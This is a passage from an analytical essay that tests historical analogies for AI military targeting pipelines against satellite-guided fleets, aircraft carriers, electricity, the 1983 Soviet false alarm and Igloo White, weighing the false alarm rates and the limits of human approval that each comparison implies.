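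The shortage of satellites that Hagt and Durnin described has largely disappeared, but outsiders know much less about whether China can combine the reports and act on them quickly enough. The limit that Biddle and Oelrich described assumes that the satellites will not survive, which is less certain with 500 of them than with a few dozen. The limit could still hold if jamming or attacks on ground stations cut the satellites off.

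The US Navy has begun to relearn how to hide. A 2023 article from the U.S. Naval Institute calls the navy's old radio-silence techniques "due for rediscovery". It reports that sailors have become less skilled with signal lamps, and suggests equipment that turns typed text into flashes of Morse code. CIMSEC, the Center for International Maritime Security, notes that the navy now lists being hard to find among its principles, but has not yet settled which office will pay for the people and equipment this requires. Beatty had remarked that interest in hiding fleets comes and goes, and Angevine found that each revival made little use of the previous one.

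Combat has tested only parts of this. In the 1973 war, Israeli missile boats faced Syrian and Egyptian craft whose missiles had twice the range of their own. Solomon describes how the Israelis used chaff and jamming, partly designed by guesswork, to draw the enemy's fire until the missiles ran out, then closed in and destroyed the boats. That supports using decoys against missiles in flight, but it doesn't show that decoys work against a surveillance network. In late 2023, Yemen's Houthi forces became the first to fire anti-ship ballistic missiles in combat. In March 2024 one hit the merchant ship True Confidence and killed three of its crew. Many of the ships they attacked were broadcasting their positions, and most of the missiles still missed or were shot down. No fleet trying to hide has yet fought an opponent with hundreds of satellites.

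## Where do historical analogies for AI targeting mislead?

Armies have used AI targeting pipelines for only a few years and keep most of the records secret, so people who have to judge them often reason from older systems with a longer public record. Satellites that guided missiles towards ships are the closest match. Writers on military AI also compare it with aircraft carriers and electricity. Two Cold War episodes, a Soviet false alarm and an American sensor network in Laos, are also natural comparisons.

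In *Analogy*, the psychologist Gentner (2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. By that definition, the satellites used by both Maven and the Soviet Legenda system matter little compared with people's need to fire at targets they couldn't see, based on reports that might be out of date.

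### Choosing and testing an analogy

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong concluded in *Analogies at War* (1992) that leaders tend to choose analogies by surface resemblance. He studied how American officials decided to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops in 1965. Many of them compared Vietnam with Korea, where American troops had pushed back a communist invasion. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Korea had a stable government and a United Nations mandate, and had faced an open invasion by a regular army, but his colleagues kept using the comparison.

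*Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) applies Khong's work to the Obama administration and names a second habit, availability, which means choosing the analogy that comes to mind most easily. One analogy can also lead to another. According to FPRI (2016), a foreign policy think tank, memories of the First World War influenced the American response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, which in turn influenced the response to Libya in 2011.

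The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* argues that people who use historical analogies have typically made up their minds already. If so, someone who wants an army to adopt AI quickly will probably cite aircraft carriers, and an opponent will probably cite Vietnam.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May proposed a remedy for misleading analogies. Donato's *A Framework for Foresight* (2024) explains that decision-makers should first list what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. When someone offers an analogy, they should list its likenesses and differences. May advised further discussion unless they could list at least three of each. The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time* gives an example from 1950, when North Korea invaded the South and President Truman thought of Japan in Manchuria, Italy in Ethiopia and Germany in Austria.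 Comparing the places, the wider security situation and the domestic politics makes the differences much more obvious.

Software in AI pipelines can pass a detection into a fire order, but it is unclear how often the detections are wrong in war. Many officials presume that the approving officer will catch the mistakes. People use historical analogies mostly to estimate how often detections are wrong, but that is also where they have the least evidence to check the analogies against.

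May's rule includes no way to weigh differences, and a single one can outweigh five likenesses. It helps to ask whether overlooking each difference would make the new system look safer or more dangerous than it is. Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new evidence would change a presumption. For a presumption about the approving officer, that evidence could be the share of planted false targets that officers approve.

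The choice of analogy also affects which remedies people consider. Matthijs Maas's *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, dated to 2023 by Making Science Public's 2025 *AI metaphor studies*) surveys 55 analogies for AI and sorts them by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. Calling AI a weapon draws attention to the laws of war, calling it an adviser raises questions about accuracy and human judgement, and calling it a complex adaptive system draws attention to the risk of normal accidents. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons, combatants, child soldiers and animals, and each comparison has different legal consequences.

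An analogy used to predict can be wrong, as when a comparison with ships leads an army to expect few false alarms and it gets thousands. Maas thinks an analogy can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose, which is reasonable for a metaphor that directs attention but too lenient for a prediction. Analogies may also sway people less than their critics fear. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than those who read about it as a "virus", but a majority of both groups favoured them.

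The main defence of historical analogy is that planners may have nothing better. Donato quotes the historian Robert Crowcroft, who calls the past "our sole repository for information about what works and what does not". The Strategist concedes that in a crisis, history is all leaders have left. This defence is strong for a new weapon system with a short and secret record, since a planner who refuses to discuss analogies will probably still rely on one without saying so. But it weakens as that record grows. An army can replay recorded video through its software or plant false targets in its own feed, and the results of such tests should count for more than any comparison with the 1970s.

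### What satellite-guided fleets and AI pipelines share

The comparison between the two is an inference from their separate histories, not a published finding. They seem alike in five ways, none of which depends on how a computer recognises a target.

With both Soviet radar satellites and drones, a report about a moving target becomes less useful with delay, and identifying a target is harder than detecting it. A satellite could find a ship without showing its type, much as a drone's camera can find a truck without showing whose it is.

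Both also depend on organisations sharing what they know, which they may not do. In the Outlaw Hawk trial of 1972 and before the strike on the school in Minab, someone had the right information, but it didn't reach the people who needed it.

Opponents also adapt. The US Navy disguised its carriers by fitting nearly all its warships with the same radar, and an army facing an image recogniser could similarly put its launchers on a common commercial truck. The recogniser might still find every truck, but its labels would be much less useful for deciding which ones to attack.

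A targeting chain can exist on paper for years before it works, as happened with the anti-ship Tomahawk's satellite connection and with China's first anti-ship ballistic missiles. For an AI pipeline, it is more useful to know when the whole chain last worked under realistic conditions than when its target-recognition software won a contract, which may have been much earlier.

### Where the fleet comparison misleads

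The sea contains few large ships, but land contains many objects that look alike. Suppose a drone loses track of a rocket launcher, which then drives at 30 kilometres an hour for half an hour. It could be anywhere within 15 kilometres of that point, an area of about 707 square kilometres. If each square kilometre contains ten other trucks (an invented figure), the area contains about 7,070. A detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of them would produce about 141 false alarms and at most one correct detection.

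In the earlier naval example, the area contained an average of only 0.7 other ships after a half-hour delay, so the same detector would produce a false alarm about once in 70 searches. Knowing that the launcher must stay on roads helps less than it might seem, because the other trucks are on the roads too. The fleet comparison is therefore far too reassuring about mistaken identity and who is likely to be nearby when the missile arrives.

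The naval analogy also misleads when the target is a building. A naval planner calculates the area of uncertainty from the target's speed, which is zero for a building, so under this formula an old report is as good as a new one. An old report on the Minab school still gave the correct position, but the building had since become a school. On land, a pipeline needs to limit the age of its information about a target's identity, as well as about the target's position.

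Another difference is that engineers could predict a radar satellite's failures better than they can predict a trained recogniser's. They could calculate before launch how much a higher orbit would weaken the echo, but no comparable calculation predicts how a recogniser will perform when sand covers a road. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* reports that, according to American officials who spoke to Bloomberg, Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. The naval record is too reassuring because it suggests that a good engineer can list a system's weak points in advance.

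However, the contrast between older systems and learned models is limited. Engineers could use physics to predict how strong a ship's signal would be, but not whether its captain would switch off the radar. Analysts also learned from examples to recognise individual radars, and they could make mistakes. Learned models are easier to test in one respect, because testers can run one on a million stored images in an afternoon but could not send a satellite over the same fleet that many times.

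Software also changes much faster than satellites. Once a satellite was in orbit, engineers could do little about its hardware, so a known weakness might last for the whole mission. Engineers can correct a recogniser in days. The fleet comparison therefore overstates both how long a known fault will persist and how long test results stay valid.

In the earlier example, 300 practice attacks without a mistaken target ruled out error rates above about 1 per cent. If the army spreads those attacks over a year and engineers update the software every week, each version gets about six trials. Six successes are compatible with an error rate as high as 39 per cent, because a system with that rate would still pass all six trials about 5 per cent of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). This calculation treats every version as new, which is too pessimistic, since most updates change little. But the army would need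 evidence of how much the updates changed before it could combine the results.

Frequent updates also make it harder for users to judge when to trust a system. Donato cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's warning that people can't trust their intuition without "stable regularities in the environment". A crew that used the same receiver for years could learn when to doubt it. An officer who has learned that a recogniser confuses launchers with milk lorries may not know that engineers fixed that fault last week, or that the update introduced a new one.

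Early naval targeting systems seem to have relied on people to pass information from one step to the next, a job machines now do. In the late 1970s, several people handled an American satellite report before a submarine's crew typed it in. If four people handled a report and each had an independent one-in-five chance of noticing a wrong identification, together they would catch 59 per cent of such mistakes. If software replaced three of them, the remaining person would catch 20 per cent. These rates are invented, and four people who saw only the same message would catch less than 59 per cent. Still, citing the early system as proof that long chains are manageable overlooks the people who may have made that one manageable.

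The later naval system is a better match because by 1990 the US Navy had already removed many of the human links without AI. But naval engineers built a fixed connection that they could test before use, while a kill web or a group of AI agents may create a new connection during an attack. The fleet comparison is too reassuring about connections created during an attack, but too alarming if someone takes the garbled and late messages of 1972 as typical of machine links today.

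Ownership has also changed. Governments ran Legenda and its American counterpart, Parcae, and almost no one else could afford such systems. The cancelled Clipper Bow satellite alone would have cost $600 million. Lawfare, a national security website, reports that the demonstration behind Project Maven used a model that a San Francisco startup had trained on unclassified drone video for $120,000. The model could do little more than put a white dot on certain objects, so the two prices aren't directly comparable. But the difference suggests that many more armies can afford to start building a pipeline than could ever have launched ocean-surveillance satellites.

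Companies also bring in data about civilians that no naval satellite collected. Clearview AI, which offered its face-recognition service to Ukraine, claims to hold ten billion images of faces, two billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues note that the system's overall reliability remains unclear. The naval case is therefore too reassuring about spread and privacy. It is less misleading about dependence on suppliers, because the US Navy already worried that Washington would point the satellites elsewhere in a crisis. It is too alarming about secrecy, since outsiders can now buy satellite pictures and check some official claims.

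### Aircraft carriers

In *How revisiting naval aviation’s lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, Daniels asks what the Pentagon can learn from the US Navy's adoption of aircraft carriers between the world wars. The navy was planning for a specific opponent, Japan, and a specific ocean. Its war college tried out ideas in games, and the fleet then tested them in large exercises called Fleet Problems and rigorously analysed the results. Admiral William Moffett brought pilots into the main officer corps so that they could rise to command carriers and fleets. Within about two decades, carriers had replaced battleships as the navy's main weapon.

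Aircraft carriers and AI present military services with similar organisational problems. In both cases, a service has a promising technology, a powerful older way of working and little idea of what the new equipment does best. But Daniels notes that AI is spread across all the services, while a carrier is one kind of ship in one service. He adds that private companies lead AI's development, and that an application that works in one setting may fail in another. He warns against exercises that assume AI will perform consistently.

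His comparison is good evidence for realistic experiments and for giving people who understand the technology a career. It offers little evidence about mistaken attacks, although the history of carriers includes some instructive ones. On 7 May 1942, in the Battle of the Coral Sea, Japanese scouts reported an American oil tanker and a destroyer as a carrier and a cruiser, and a large Japanese strike attacked them. The same morning, an American pilot's coding error turned a report of smaller warships into a report of two carriers. The American commander launched most of his strike aircraft, and partly by luck they found and sank a different carrier.

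Applying those errors to AI is an inference, but they fit well, because each side committed most of a fleet's striking power on the basis of one wrong label. Carrier aviation is too reassuring when told only as a success story, since it makes slow adoption look like the main danger. The analogy can also exaggerate the danger of falling behind. There was a clear winner at sea in 1942, but an army that fields a recogniser six months after its rival may have lost very little.

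### Electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI with electricity because both are general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread to many uses and depend on changes in other technologies. They argue that such technologies affect armies broadly, raise the output of the industry behind those armies, and have their largest effects late. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity's full effect on manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. Replacing a factory's steam engine with one large electric motor saved little energy. The main gains came after owners redesigned factories so that each machine had its own motor.

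Ding and Dafoe conclude that armies backed by a strong civilian industry benefit most. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage. Its electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. Other scholars expect commercial AI to spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armies. The disagreement depends partly on what counts as having the technology. Ding and Dafoe wouldn't call an army electrified just because it had bought one dynamo, and by the same reasoning 100,000 Maven accounts don't show that the American military has reorganised itself around AI. Ukraine's DELTA could support either side, because the country that built it is much poorer than the United States but has a capable software industry.

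The main weakness of comparing AI with electricity, when applied to targeting, is scale. The comparison concerns decades and whole armies, whereas one faulty connection can cause a mistaken strike within minutes. It is too reassuring about safety, because someone who hears that the largest effects will come late may wrongly conclude that there is time to delay testing. It does usefully correct the opposite exaggeration, that the first army to buy AI will dominate at once. Wood and colleagues also quote a comparison of AI with electricity, but use it to argue that people should judge particular systems. For example, an officer in 1898 who knew that electricity would transform warfare still wouldn't have known from that whether the searchlights at New York's harbour forts worked.

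Naval director firing, an electrical system, does resemble a pipeline in structure. By 1914 about half the British battle fleet had it, which let a central director aim and fire all of a ship's main guns together with one trigger. According to Ding and Dafoe, every ship in that fleet also had a central station that calculated the range. A wrong range sent every shell to the wrong place. One can infer a parallel with AI errors, since one wrong label can reach every weapon in a kill web. But the gunners could see the splashes and correct the next salvo, while a missile strike on the wrong lorry looks like any other hit on a screen.

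### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre south of Moscow, had minutes to advise his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

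The resemblance to AI targeting is again an inference. A machine gave a confident report that was wrong for a reason its designers had not planned for, and a person compared that report with other knowledge. The case supports giving officers a second source, an understanding of the system's limits and permission to disbelieve the system.

Petrov's alarm was much less likely to be real than the targets proposed in the earlier example with an independent second check. Suppose the chance of an American attack that night was one in 100,000, and that such an alarm was 1,000 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The chance of an attack after the alarm would still have been only about 1 per cent. In the earlier example, 96 per cent of the proposed targets were real, so an officer who rejected them all would usually be wrong, and some of the launchers left alone would fire. General scepticism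 was nearly enough in 1983, but a targeting officer has to work out which proposals to doubt.

That officer also reviews proposals as a matter of routine. At 50 proposals an hour, an eight-hour shift brings 400, and if one in 100 is wrong, the officer has to find four mistakes among 396 correct proposals that look much the same. Petrov dealt with one extraordinary event and had every reason to give it his full attention. People also remember him because he was right, so his case is weak evidence of how often other officers would have made the same choice. The analogy therefore overstates how reliable human approval is as a safeguard. It also overstates the stakes of any single mistake, since a wrong target in a conventional war rarely threatens a nuclear exchange.

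### Igloo White

From 1967 the United States built a sensing-to-targeting pipeline without modern AI along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the routes through Laos by which North Vietnam supplied its forces in the South. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration, the sensor network had a zone of 100 by 40 kilometres for detecting vehicles and one of 100 by 20 kilometres for detecting people on foot. Correll's *Igloo White* puts the number of air-dropped sensors at 20,000. Microphones and vibration detectors picked up passing trucks, and aircraft relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand. Computers there helped staff estimate where a convoy was heading, and aircraft then attacked it.

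The Air Force measured success largely by counting trucks destroyed or damaged, and claimed about 20,000 in the 1970–71 dry season. Crews often judged the results at night from hits, fires and explosions, but daylight photographs showed far fewer wrecks. In 1971 a Senate staff report found that most officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 per cent. Even a correct count wouldn't have shown how many supplies got through. In spring 1972 North Vietnam attacked the South with tanks and heavy artillery, some of which had come down the Trail.

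The White House's figures for the war on Iran similarly count targets without measuring the effect of striking them. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* relays part of the breakdown of the 13,000 targets: over 2,000 command targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House called all the targets legitimate, while critics blamed overreliance on AI for errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. The count can't settle that dispute or show how many of Iran's air defences still worked after the strikes. The comparison with Igloo White is an inference, but in both cases a pipeline makes strikes easy to count, and commanders may come to mistake the number of strikes for their effect.

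The Igloo White sensor network makes assessing a strike look harder than it is for a modern force. When a vibration detector fell silent, its operators couldn't tell from the signal whether a truck had been destroyed or had parked, whereas a modern force can often photograph the site within hours. But the comparison also understates the difficulty of identifying targets, because planners treated nearly all traffic in the zones as hostile, which nobody could reasonably do in a town. Better assessment is also of limited use to outsiders if it stays secret. PACAF's *Igloo White* (1970), the Air Force's own account of the network from July 1968 to December 1969, is dated 10 January 1970 but was classified and unavailable to the public at the time.

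### What each analogy can support

| Analogy | Status of the comparison with AI | Can support | Cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-guided fleets | Inference | Checking the age and identity of every report; testing the links as well as the weapon | An estimate of false alarms or civilian deaths on land |
| Aircraft carriers | Published by Daniels; the point about Coral Sea is an inference | Realistic experiments and careers for specialists | A claim that faster adoption makes targeting more accurate |
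| Electricity | Published by Ding and Dafoe; the point about director firing is an inference | Expecting broad, slow effects that depend on civilian industry | A judgement about whether a particular pipeline is safe |
| False alarm of 1983 | Inference | Giving officers other evidence and the right to disbelieve a machine | Confidence that officers will catch errors in a routine stream |
| Igloo White | Inference | Distrust of strike counts as a measure of success | An error rate for modern image recognition |
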